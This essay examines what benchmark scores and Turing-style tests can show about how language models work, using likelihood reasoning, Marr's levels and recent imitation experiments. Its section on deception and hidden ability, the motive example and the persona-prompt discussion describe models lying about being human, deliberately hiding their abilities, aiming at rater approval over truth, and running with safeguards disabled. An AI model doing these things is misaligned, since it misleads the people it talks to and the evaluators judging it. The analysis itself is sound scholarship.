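# What Benchmarks and the Turing Test Can Show About How Language Models Work

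## From a test score to a claim about the mind behind it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with one another and with people. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. Both record behaviour, but companies, journalists and researchers cite the results as evidence for larger conclusions, such as that a system understands language or reasons as people do. Whether the results support such conclusions depends on what else one knows about the system and the test.

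### How a language model gets its answers and its score

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, the programs underneath chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, describes their training in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review). A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple units. The connections between these units have adjustable strengths, called weights. In training, the network receives text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program calculates how much to change each weight so that the actual next word becomes more probable.

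Repeating this over vast quantities of text produces a network that writes fluently. Developers then train it further on conversations, instructions, and human workers' choices of the best reply among several. No one writes down the procedure the model uses to answer a question. That procedure, whatever it is, is stored in the model's weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights.

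Scoring is much simpler. GSM8K, a popular benchmark of basic mathematics, consists of over eight thousand word problems at primary-school level. The examiner puts problems to the model, compares each final answer with the answer key, and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The usual score is accuracy:

accuracy = number of correct answers / number of questions

A model that solves 950 out of 1,000 problems scores 95%, but the score doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Two models that score 95% may even have failed on entirely different sets of fifty problems.

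### Four claims from one score

People draw four different claims from a test score: that the system gave certain answers, that it has a general ability, that it works in a certain way, and that it has a certain goal. Each claim after the first needs additional evidence, but everyday words such as "understands" or "is honest" tend to combine them.

*Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) describes a case in which the first two differ. Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to know whether GPT-3 could solve problems by analogy. He and his colleagues adapted Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of picture puzzles in which one continues a pattern of shapes, to use sequences of numbers instead. Webb built the puzzles from scratch so that they could not have been in GPT-3's training data. On some of the study's analogy tests, GPT-3 did better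 than a group of undergraduates.

The same researchers gave GPT-3 a story about a genie who moves jewels between two bottles, then asked it how to move gumballs from one bowl to another with objects such as a posterboard and a cardboard tube. The story hints at the solution, and according to Webb children see it easily. GPT-3 mostly proposed elaborate procedures that made no mechanical sense. The model is several generations old, and its failures may have no bearing on current models. Still, it was clear in both experiments what GPT-3 had answered, and the answers alone did not settle whether it "could reason by analogy". Mitchell also questioned the successes, because turning pictures into digits removes the visual part of the puzzle, so solving the digit version is not the same as solving Raven's.

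Psychologists call an ability such as reasoning by analogy a construct, meaning something that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating a test score as a measure of the construct. Benchmark designers often name a test after an ability without asking whether the score measures it. Mitchell, in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, calls names such as "reading comprehension" and "commonsense reasoning" a "wishful mnemonic" because they describe what the designers hope the data set tests.

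A person's test score is usually fair evidence of ability, though some people are simply good at exams. We can assume that someone who passes a bar exam has not memorised a large part of the internet, and we can often expect a person with one skill to have related ones. Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that neither assumption is safe for a language model. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make the same point about theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to oneself and others. Psychologists have independent reasons to believe that people have this capacity, because it emerges early in childhood and can vary independently of general intelligence. This background evidence strengthens the case that a child who answers a theory-of-mind test correctly has the capacity, but identical answers from a model lack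 that support unless someone gathers comparable evidence about models.

Low scores need the same care. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, what a speaker is able to do, from performance, what the speaker does under particular conditions. A tired person who garbles a long sentence still knows the grammar. Sceptics about language models usually invoke the distinction to discount successes, but Millière and Buckner observe that it also applies to failures, since a model may have an ability and still make errors because of the test conditions. They add that anyone who blames the conditions should have separate evidence for doing so. Without that requirement, no failure could count as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

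The claim that a system works in a certain way concerns its mechanism, the internal process by which it turns an input into an answer. And the claim that it aims at a certain thing concerns its motive, meaning what its behaviour is directed at across changing circumstances. (The word implies nothing about feelings.)

### Two ways to multiply 25 by 16

Anna and Ben each multiply 25 by 16. Anna works in columns, adding 25 times 6 (150) to 25 times 10 (250) to get 400. Ben repeatedly doubles one number and halves the other, turning 25 times 16 into 50 times 8, then 100 times 4, which is 400. An examiner who sees only their answers gives both full marks and can't tell that they used different methods.

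The neuroscientist David Marr, who studied vision, offered a vocabulary for this. He held that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels. At the top is what the device computes, and why that is the right thing to compute. In the middle is the procedure, together with the form in which the device represents its inputs and outputs. At the bottom is the physical material that carries the procedure out. Marr's own example was a cash register. What it computes is addition. Its procedure is typically to take decimal digits, start from the right and carry. Its material may be cogs or circuits. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure in entirely different material. (An earlier scheme, by Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, with an extra one between the algorithm and the hardware.)

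Anna and Ben are alike at the top level, since both multiply, and at the bottom level, since both use a brain. They differ at the middle level, where most disputes about mechanism in language models belong.

Carl cannot multiply, but he happens to remember that 25 times 16 is 400, so he also gets full marks. He differs from the others even at the top level, because what he computes agrees with multiplication on this pair of numbers and hardly any others. A test with a finite number of questions therefore leaves some doubt about what a system computes, as well as how it does so.

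Marr's levels also help with two remarks that sceptics often make about language models, that they "only predict the next word" and that they "only multiply matrices". Both are true. The first describes the task developers trained the model on, and the second describes the arithmetic the computer runs, but neither identifies the procedure in between. Millière and Buckner call the mistake of relying on such descriptions the Re-description Fallacy. They argue that one could in principle write out an entire language model as a single mathematical function and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. In their view, a mechanistic explanation must identify the system's parts, describe how they interact, and show how their organisation produces the system's behaviour.

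Even a complete account of the procedure may not reveal the motive. Suppose Ben keeps a market stall. He may multiply correctly because he wants to charge customers the right price, or because he wants to win their trust before overcharging them on a large order. His arithmetic is the same in both cases, but we can learn which motive he has by watching a sale where honesty costs him money. A similar problem arises with language models trained on human choices, because raters often prefer true answers. A model whose behaviour is directed at truth and one whose behaviour is directed at approval would then give the same answers whenever the raters know the facts.

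### When a score counts as evidence

There is a simple rule for deciding what a score can do in such cases. Let A and B be two rival mechanisms, and write P(score | A) for the probability of obtaining the score if A is at work. The score supports A over B only if

P(score | A) > P(score | B)

and the strength of the support is the ratio of the first to the second. Philosophers of science know this as the law of likelihood, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* derives it from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, the formula is:

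odds of A against B after the test = odds before the test × P(score | A) / P(score | B)

In an example with invented numbers, an examiner wonders whether a pupil multiplies by a general procedure (A) or from memorised answers (B), and thinks B four times as likely. The pupil gets a perfect score on a test of twenty sums from a well-known textbook. If a perfect score has a probability of 0.9 under either mechanism, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1 in favour of memorising. The examiner then sets twenty new sums with larger numbers. A perfect score now has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.001 under B. The ratio is 900, so a perfect score would move the odds to 225 to 1 in favour of the general procedure.

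The pupil's mark was the same on both occasions, and all the evidence came from the difference between what the two mechanisms predicted. Similarly, when a company announces a record score, how surprising the score is does not matter by itself. If both hypotheses gave the score a one-in-a-million chance, it is useless for choosing between them. A hard test is informative about mechanism only if its difficulty reduces the chance of a high score more under one hypothesis than under the other.

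Mistakes can be informative for the same reason. If Anna forgets to carry the 3 when she multiplies 25 by 6, she gets 120 instead of 150 and ends with 370. If Ben leaves out a doubling, he ends with 200. A person who works in columns is much more likely to answer 370 than a person who doubles. An examiner who scores both answers 0 discards the only information the test produced about procedure.

The rule compares only the mechanisms someone has thought of, so a score that supports A over B may support some third mechanism even more. This is one reason human exams transfer badly to machines. Examiners can ignore the possibility that a person has read most of the published practice questions, because it is so improbable, but for a language model it is a serious hypothesis that anyone interpreting the score has to consider.

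The rule itself is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the classical school of statistics, which goes back to R. A. Fisher and to Neyman and Pearson, rejects it. Its strictest supporters, the likelihoodists, accept it only where each hypothesis fixes exact probabilities for the data. The hypothesis that a model reasons doesn't fix exact probabilities for its scores, so researchers have to judge them, and two competent researchers may reach very different values. This is a smaller problem for showing that a score does not favour one mechanism over another than for showing that it does. If two mechanisms predict the same score, researchers can't use it to distinguish them, and they don't need exact probabilities to see this.

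### Millière's question

In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken* (2024), the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that companies such as OpenAI advertise high scores on behavioural tests as a sign of intelligence, and that this habit comes from the Turing test. He holds that there are hard limits to what behaviour can show about intelligence, and that researchers should stop chasing scores and study the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. He thinks part of the problem is that experts have no agreed way to evaluate what AI systems can do, so one reader can see a result as a parlour trick while another sees the same result as a step towards superhuman intelligence.

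The essay also invokes Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Developers compete for the top place on public leaderboards, so they tune their models to whatever raises the score. The score tracked the ability reasonably well before developers started optimizing for it, but then became a less reliable measure. Millière and Buckner find tests of "natural language understanding" the most striking example. Models soon beat the human baseline on these tests, which at face value would mean that they understood language better than people do, but the same models kept making obvious mistakes elsewhere.

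A mathematics benchmark is only loosely connected to the Turing test, since it does not ask a model to pass for a person, but in both cases the examiner looks only at the outputs. Human ability has also lasted as a standard of comparison. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a research centre at Cambridge, presents an article in *Science* arguing that the Turing test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes talk of artificial general intelligence, years after researchers largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark.

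Other people think that broad competent behaviour is enough evidence of understanding. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* takes its title from a common complaint. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Mitchell discusses in The Yale Review, argues that to predict the next word of any text really well, a network has to learn about the world the text describes, including people and what they want. In terms of likelihoods, he is betting that P(score | no understanding) becomes very small once the tests are varied enough. Millière would have to reply that some other mechanism, which nobody would call understanding, predicts the same scores. Whether such mechanisms exist, and how much they can explain, is largely a question for experiments.

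## How the Turing test works and what passing it shows

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing observed that if the answer depends on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. He wanted to avoid an argument about definitions, so he replaced the question with a party game, whose outcome people can observe.

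### The imitation game

Three people play the first version. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, and all three communicate by typed messages so that the interrogator can't hear the players' voices. The interrogator knows the players only as X and Y and must decide which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, he might reply that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that the interrogator shouldn't listen to the other player, but this helps little because the man can write the same thing.

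Turing then gives the man's part to a machine. By his standard, the machine succeeds if the interrogator decides wrongly as often as in the game between a man and a woman. This standard includes no fixed percentage or time limit. It is a little unclear whom the machine should imitate, since the man was imitating a woman. But later in the paper Turing has a man play the part of B, and modern experimenters usually ask the machine to pass for a human of either sex.

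Turing saw two advantages in the game. Typed messages separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, so a machine is not penalized for lacking human skin. Questions and answers can also cover almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the contestant declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry), a chess problem, and the sum 34,957 + 70,764. The sample answer to the sum, given after about thirty seconds, is 105,621, but the correct answer is 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error. He does point out that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine, so a machine pretending to be a man would presumably need to be slow and inaccurate on purpose.

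Turing also forecast in the paper that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. People have often treated these numbers as the pass mark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they belong only to the forecast, and anyone who runs the test can choose a different duration or percentage. This reading fits a 1952 radio discussion, cited in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026), in which Turing said that it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass. If a 30% rate of wrong verdicts had been enough to pass, he would have doubled his estimate in two years. More likely, he thought the performance he had forecast fell well short of passing.

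### One conversation or two

In the same discussion, Turing described a two-party form of the test, in which a jury questions a single contestant and decides whether it is a human or a machine. In the three-party form, a judge talks to a person and a machine at once and must say which is the person.

Two-party and three-party results have to be interpreted differently. In a two-party test, every machine fools a judge who takes everybody for human. In a three-party test, the same judge has to choose between two contestants, and if they seem equally human, the machine wins about half of the time. A 50% win rate is therefore the result to expect in a three-party test when judges can't tell the difference. A two-party result is hard to interpret unless the experimenters also report how often judges accept real people as human.

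Most early claims about language models came from two-party tests. The largest was an online game called "Human or Not?", in which about 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had been talking to a human or a chatbot. Temtsin and colleagues report that players identified the chatbots correctly about 60% of the time. In another two-party experiment with five-minute chats, judges identified GPT-4 correctly in only 46 of 100 games.

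In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tried a very small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, in both forms of the test. When they instructed it to behave like a person with quirks and typing errors, 18 of 41 participants (44%) identified it correctly after two minutes in a single chat, and 22 of 31 (71%) did after five minutes with the model and a person side by side. Without that instruction, accuracy was 68% in the single chat and 93% in the paired one.

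The second conversation accounts for only part of the difference between these results. The paired version was also longer, paid a bonus for correct answers, and used a quiz to exclude inattentive participants. In the single-chat version, the partner was always a machine, so judges who tended to assume they were talking to a person would lower the accuracy even if they could easily tell people from machines. Still, the experiment shows that a modest change of format can turn an apparent pass into a clear failure for the same model.

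### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the best-known three-party test of language models. They released the study as a preprint in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in May 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates from their university and, for a second study, 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The interrogator chatted with a human witness and a machine in separate chats on a split screen. After five minutes, the interrogator had to say which one they thought was human, rate their confidence and explain the choice.

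Participants played eight rounds each, sometimes as interrogator and sometimes as witness, for a total of 1,023 games. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 (the version with 405 billion weights), and ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA picks out keywords in what a person types and answers with stock phrases, often by turning a statement into a question. It served as a check on the interrogators, because those who can't tell ELIZA from a person are either not trying or have no workable method.

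GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 played under two prompts, which are written instructions a model receives before a conversation. The short prompt told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test. The persona prompt also gave it a character to play, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The win rate in the table is the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human. The last column comes from a replication with fifteen-minute games, for which Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people from Prolific.

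| Machine | Persona prompt | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 | yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | no | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | yes | not tested | 59% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA | no | 23% | 17% |

Llama's 56% with the persona prompt was statistically indistinguishable from an even split, so it passed by the usual definition. GPT-4.5's 73% is stranger because it is well above half. According to Temtsin and colleagues, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 as the machine in 24% of 147 games with Prolific participants and 31% of 107 games with students. They therefore mistook it for the person in about 186 of 254 games, compared with about 127 expected from guessing. Interrogators who noticed no difference between the two witnesses would have split evenly,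 so these interrogators did notice a difference but usually took it as evidence that the machine was the person.

Rahimov and colleagues regard such a result as a sign that something went wrong, because they think a machine should never do better than a human. They have several complaints about the procedure. Players switched roles, which may have confused them, and earned no bonus for correct answers. Interrogators became less accurate in later rounds, though one would expect practice to help. Nearly a quarter of verdicts on ELIZA were wrong.

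The ELIZA figure does suggest that some interrogators were careless, but carelessness can't explain the 73%. An interrogator who guesses at random picks the machine half the time, so random guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%, up for ELIZA and down for GPT-4.5. Random guessing might explain why Llama got as high as 56%. To get well above 50%, a machine has to match the interrogators' idea of a person better than the real witness does, which is possible whenever that idea is wrong. For example, if interrogators expect young people to type carelessly, a student who punctuates properly is at a disadvantage.

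The fifteen-minute games show that the language models' success in the five-minute games was not due only to the short time limit. Llama, the only language model in both sets, won 56% of its games in each. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games, but OpenAI then withdrew it, and its replacement, GPT-5, won 59% of its fifteen-minute games. That drop could be due to the extra time, the different model or both.

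### What the persona prompt changed

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without changing the model's weights. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge of history and the same mathematical ability under either prompt. If the win rate measured intelligence, a page of advice about slang and shyness would have raised the model from well below the human standard to well above it.

GPT-4o's result also shows this. Its win rate was 21%, slightly below ELIZA's 23%, although it can write programs and translate between dozens of languages and ELIZA can only rearrange phrases. GPT-4o played without a persona, and judges presumably recognized it as a machine by its politeness and fluency.

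One could reply that the persona only brought out an ability the model already had. Bergen more or less agrees, saying in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that would take. So Jones and Bergen supplied the strategy that the models carried out. In Turing's game, the man has to devise his own strategy, and working out what will convince a stranger may require more understanding of people than following instructions does.

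The interrogators' choice of questions also limits what the test could measure. Jones and Bergen found small talk, such as questions about a witness's day or personal details, in 61% of games. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The games left little room for anything else, since the median conversation had about eight messages, four from each side, according to Rahimov and colleagues. Interrogators tended to identify a witness as human if the witness made small spelling mistakes, seemed not to know about some topic, and answered directly and informally. Bergen doubts that Turing had such traits in mind.

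A system that passes a Turing test might have general intelligence like a person's, or it might be very good at casual chat and have large gaps elsewhere. Either system would have nearly the same chance of fooling the interrogator in a five-minute conversation about the weekend, so passing such a test is hardly any evidence for the first possibility over the second. It is strong evidence, though, that the system can do more than produce canned replies like ELIZA's.

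### A stricter game with the opposite result

Temtsin and colleagues argue that nobody before them had followed Turing's instructions closely enough to say whether a machine can pass. They ran the game at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, using laptops in separate rooms. There was no time limit, and interrogators ended a conversation when they were ready. They then used sticky notes to label one of the two laptops in front of them "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". Each participant played only once, after a practice session with a dummy chatbot.

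The experimenters also ran the game between a man and a woman, which other experimenters had skipped, to find out how often interrogators go wrong when both contestants are people. After exclusions, they had 37 of these games and 37 between a person and a computer, GPT-4-Turbo. Interrogators identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 games (43%), which is statistically no different from guessing, and identified the computer correctly in 36 (97%).

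This result clearly fails Turing's standard. In practice, that standard was close to the 50% mark that Jones and Bergen used, so the choice of pass mark can't explain why the two experiments disagree. GPT-4.5 with its persona would have passed under either standard.

Temtsin and colleagues emphasise the time limit as the explanation. Their games with the computer lasted about 14 minutes on average, and very few ended within five. But they found no effect of duration on whether the interrogator was right, and with only one wrong verdict in the computer games, there was hardly any variation for duration to explain. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute replication is better evidence, and in it the models with personas still won more than half of their games. Temtsin and colleagues reply that fifteen minutes is still a limit and that the win rates had moved closer to 50%. The second claim holds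 when GPT-5 is compared with GPT-4.5, but not for Llama.

A more obvious difference is the model. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and was several generations old by the August 2026 version of the paper. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models because progress has become incremental. That view is hard to reconcile with the results for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, although neither has been tested under the New Zealand rules.

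The prompt probably mattered as well. It told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at the University of Canterbury, to make frequent grammatical errors, and to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences". Formality was one of the reasons Jones and Bergen's interrogators suspected a machine. The invented identity was also risky, because the interrogators came from the same university and could ask about the campus. That left much more room for mistakes than posing as an anonymous young person to strangers online. Jones and Bergen's students, who could also draw on local knowledge, did slightly better than the Prolific participants.

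No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. It seems safe to conclude that an older model with an unhelpful prompt fails when interrogators have time and common ground, and that newer models with a good prompt pass in short conversations between strangers. Both results can be correct because "the Turing test" refers to a family of experiments, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing another.

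### Imitation in language and vision

Machines can imitate more than conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, according to the research index Frontier. Three tasks involved language: writing captions for images, giving the first word that comes to mind after a cue word, and conversation. The other three involved vision: naming objects in a picture, estimating colours, and predicting where people look. Then 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges tried to tell the human responses from the machine ones in 72,191 tests.

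The team call these tests "Turing-like" because in most of them a judge looked at a single response, or read a finished conversation, and could not ask anything. An earlier version of the study, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, sets out the scoring. Write p(H|H) for the share of human responses that judges label human and p(M|M) for the share of machine responses that they label machine. Then

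detectability = ½ × [p(H|H) + p(M|M)]

A detectability of 1 means that judges are always right, and 0.5 means that they do no better than chance. In the preprint's conversation task, judges labelled people as human 66% of the time and machines as machines 47% of the time, so detectability was 0.57. It was also 0.57 for captions and only 0.53 for word associations. Because detectability averages accuracy on people and on machines, the trusting judge from the two-party test, who would get 100% on people and 0% on machines, would score 0.5. Judges also often mistook people for machines, about a third of the time in the conversation task.

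The outcome was different when judges could ask questions. In a live three-party test, interrogators chose their own topics and tried to expose the machine, and they told GPT-3.5-Turbo from a person every time. The finished conversations about films and sports apparently hadn't included the questions that would have exposed the machines. According to Frontier's summary of the journal version, interrogators did not repeat this success against a newer model, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, after the researchers had disabled its safeguards.

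The AI judges were mostly simple statistical classifiers, yet they detected machine responses better than people did. In most tests they had an advantage, because the researchers trained them on labelled examples and gave the human judges no training. When a classifier learned from only as many examples as people saw in a separate experiment, people did better at colour estimation, but the classifier still did better in two other vision tasks. The machine responses therefore differed from the human ones in regular ways that the human judges missed. In Marr's terms, a machine whose outputs differ systematically from people's is not computing quite the same thing, let alone using the same procedure.

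The other finding is that success at imitation had almost no correlation with conventional measures of performance on AI tasks. If both measured intelligence, we would expect systems that do well on one to do well on the other. The conventional measures are themselves quite narrow, so the lack of correlation does not show which is the better guide to intelligence, but it makes it hard to treat either as a measure of one general ability.

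### Fallible judges

A headline saying that a chatbot passed the Turing test can mean very little. At a 2014 event marking sixty years since Turing's death, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine and fooled 33% of the judges. The organisers announced that it had passed because Turing had forecast 70% correct identifications. Temtsin and colleagues note that the organisers were treating a prediction as a criterion. Turing's own comparison was between how often a machine and a man fool the interrogator. Men did so 57% of the time in the New Zealand games, so Goostman was far from passing by that standard.

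The character accounted for much of the program's success. Judges will forgive a foreign child for odd English and for not knowing things, and a program can use that tolerance to avoid any question it can't handle. Temtsin and colleagues see a similar trick in the earlier two-party test of GPT-4, where the prompt gave the model a persona that was young, sassy, not very knowledgeable and bad at mathematics. The contestant in Turing's sample dialogue also avoids a task when it refuses to write a sonnet. A person might well refuse once, but a persona that makes repeated refusals plausible allows a machine to pass while showing very little.

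Goostman wasn't the first program with such a score. PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot did better in a 2011 demonstration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses all three results because the trials were too small to establish how an average interrogator would do. It also answers the complaint that the test is too easy because people are easy to fool. ELIZA impressed people who had no reason to be suspicious, whereas a program in Turing's game has to reliably fool, over many trials, interrogators who know that one of the two contestants is a machine.

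Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew this, and they played more than a thousand games. They were fooled anyway, which leaves defenders of the test arguing that the interrogators asked the wrong questions.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the test along these lines against critics who thought it too easy. He argued that an unrestricted test with expert interrogators is extremely demanding, because they can raise any topic and follow up every answer. For instance, an expert could teach both contestants the rules of an invented card game and ask twenty minutes later how changing one of them would affect the best opening move. A contestant that handled hours of this would have to be able to do many things besides chat.

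This is a good defence, but it applies to a test that neither Jones and Bergen nor Temtsin and colleagues ran. Temtsin and colleagues excluded students of computer science and philosophy because Turing had said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines. Average interrogators are suited to testing whether machines can fool the public, but Dennett's expert is much more useful for finding out whether a machine has human intelligence, since a merely fluent system would be likely to get an expert's questions wrong. Rahimov and colleagues recommend changing the test to use experienced judges, longer conversations and practical tasks such as building a website.

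### Deception and hidden ability

Even with excellent judges, the test would reward pretence. A machine that answers hard sums instantly gives itself away, so to pass it has to hide that ability. This was a minor oddity in 1950, when Turing could treat arithmetic as the exception. It is more serious now because, as Bergen says, AI systems answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so they have more to hide.

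To pass the test, a machine must also be willing to lie. The human witness wants the interrogator to get the right answer and will truthfully deny being a machine, so a machine that refuses to deny it would be exposed immediately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an intelligent machine could therefore fail because it had moral objections to pretending. When Temtsin and colleagues selected a contestant, they rejected any chatbot that admitted to being a bot. The live test by Zhang and colleagues may also show the effect of this requirement. Llama 3 performed competitively after the researchers removed its safeguards, and one plausible reason is that safeguards discourage a model from claiming to be a person. The comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo is less clear, however, because that model was also older and weaker.

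Defenders of the test can answer that good deception is a sign of intelligence, because misleading someone over a long conversation requires keeping track of what that person knows and expects. This argument has some force when the machine devises the deception. It is weaker for GPT-4.5, which was given its character in the prompt and usually had to keep up the deception for only about four messages.

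### Intelligence unlike ours

Turing anticipated the objection that a machine might think quite differently from us and so imitate us badly. He called this a very strong objection, but answered that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. He was therefore offering the game as a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one, so a machine that failed might still be intelligent. On this view, GPT-4-Turbo's single success in 37 games is evidence that it was a poor imitator, but much weaker evidence about whether it was intelligent.

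The cognitive scientist Robert French accepts that a machine which really passed the test would be intelligent, but he thinks the test is so hard, and so closely tied to being human, that it is useless as a test of intelligence in general. *Subcognitive Probing* (French, 1988) gives an early version of his argument, which relies on questions he calls subcognitive. These reveal the network of unconscious associations that a person builds up by living in a human body and a human society. In one example, the interrogator asks how suitable the made-up word "Flugly" would be as the name of a film star or of a child's teddy bear. Most people have an opinion at once, and their opinions tend to agree, though few could explain why.

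French's interrogator prepares by putting many such questions to a sample of people, then asks both contestants the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average. A machine with a different history would have different associations and would lose, however clever it was. French argues that banning such questions won't help, because they can't be separated from ordinary ones. Even some of Turing's own example questions draw on such associations. In a later paper, *Peeking Behind the Screen*, he concludes that only a physical, social and behavioural carbon copy of a human being could pass.

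Language models cast some doubt on this conclusion. They have no bodies or childhoods, but they learn from enormous amounts of text by people who had both, and they may pick up from it much of what French thought required a human life. The word-association task in the preprint by Zhang and colleagues comes close to his idea. Human judges could hardly distinguish the models' associations from people's, and they labelled GPT-3's as machine-made only 41% of the time. French could fairly object that those judges relied on their impressions, whereas his interrogator compares answers with statistics collected in advance. The classifiers that served as AI judges worked roughly as his interrogator does, and they were better than people at identifying the machines. This suggests that a machine may not need a human life to seem human to a person, even if careful measurement can still expose it, as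 French argued.

### A measure of substitution

Jones and Bergen claim less for their result than the headlines did. They see the test as measuring substitutability, meaning whether a machine can stand in for a person in a conversation without the other party noticing. Bergen also calls this "humanlikeness". Neither term implies that the machine thinks as people do, and Dolan reports that the researchers warn that passing does not establish human intelligence or consciousness.

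On this reading, the persona prompt no longer counts against the result. A fraudster who wants to pass as somebody's colleague will write the best prompt available, so the win rate with a good prompt is the relevant one. The small talk is appropriate too, because strangers on the internet mostly make small talk and rarely set each other puzzles. The 73% win rate shows that a person who chats briefly with a stranger online can no longer rely on their own judgement to know whether the stranger is human.

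The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two views of what success in the game shows about thinking. On the inductive view, success is evidence that a machine can imitate or even duplicate relevant features of a thinking human's brain. On the response-dependence view, a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinker. The second view has some support in Turing, who in 1948 called intelligence an "emotional concept" and held that whether a machine thinks depends as much on us as on the machine. If this view is right, the interrogators' verdicts more or less settle whether a machine thinks, but it's awkward that changing the prompt could then turn a system that doesn't think into one that does. On the inductive view, the verdicts are only as good as the interrogators' questions. Even the best questions leave a philosophical worry, since one can imagine a machine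 that gives every right reply by looking it up in a gigantic table.

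## Whether behaviour is enough to establish intelligence

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that converses sensibly on any subject by looking up every reply in a stored list. He thought such a machine would have no intelligence, and that its possibility refutes any definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, not being smarter than other people. Philosophers still use his machine when they debate whether a language model's answers can show that it thinks.

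### Block's machine

Block first gives the behavioural view the best form he can find. If intelligence meant passing a Turing test, it would depend on how gullible the judges are, so he leaves the judges out of the definition. To allow for intelligent beings that are paralysed or that play stupid for some gain, he defines intelligence as a capacity. A system is intelligent, on this definition, if it can produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He also grants for the sake of argument that "sensible" could be defined in purely behavioural terms, though he doubts it.

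His case against this definition runs as follows:

1. English has a finite number of words, and a person can type only so many of them in an hour. The number of different conversations that fit into an hour is therefore finite.
2. A large team with enough time and money could in principle list all the conversations in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout.
3. A very simple machine could use this list to converse. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on.
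4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything the interrogator types, so the definition counts it as intelligent.
5. The machine has no intelligence of its own. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The definition is therefore wrong, and whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

Block calls this conclusion psychologism. On this view, one system could be intelligent and another not, even if they behaved alike in all actual and possible circumstances.

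Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same objection in 1956. They remarked that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses to all possible stimuli would satisfy Turing's definition without doing what we ordinarily call thinking (quoted in Shieber, 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*).

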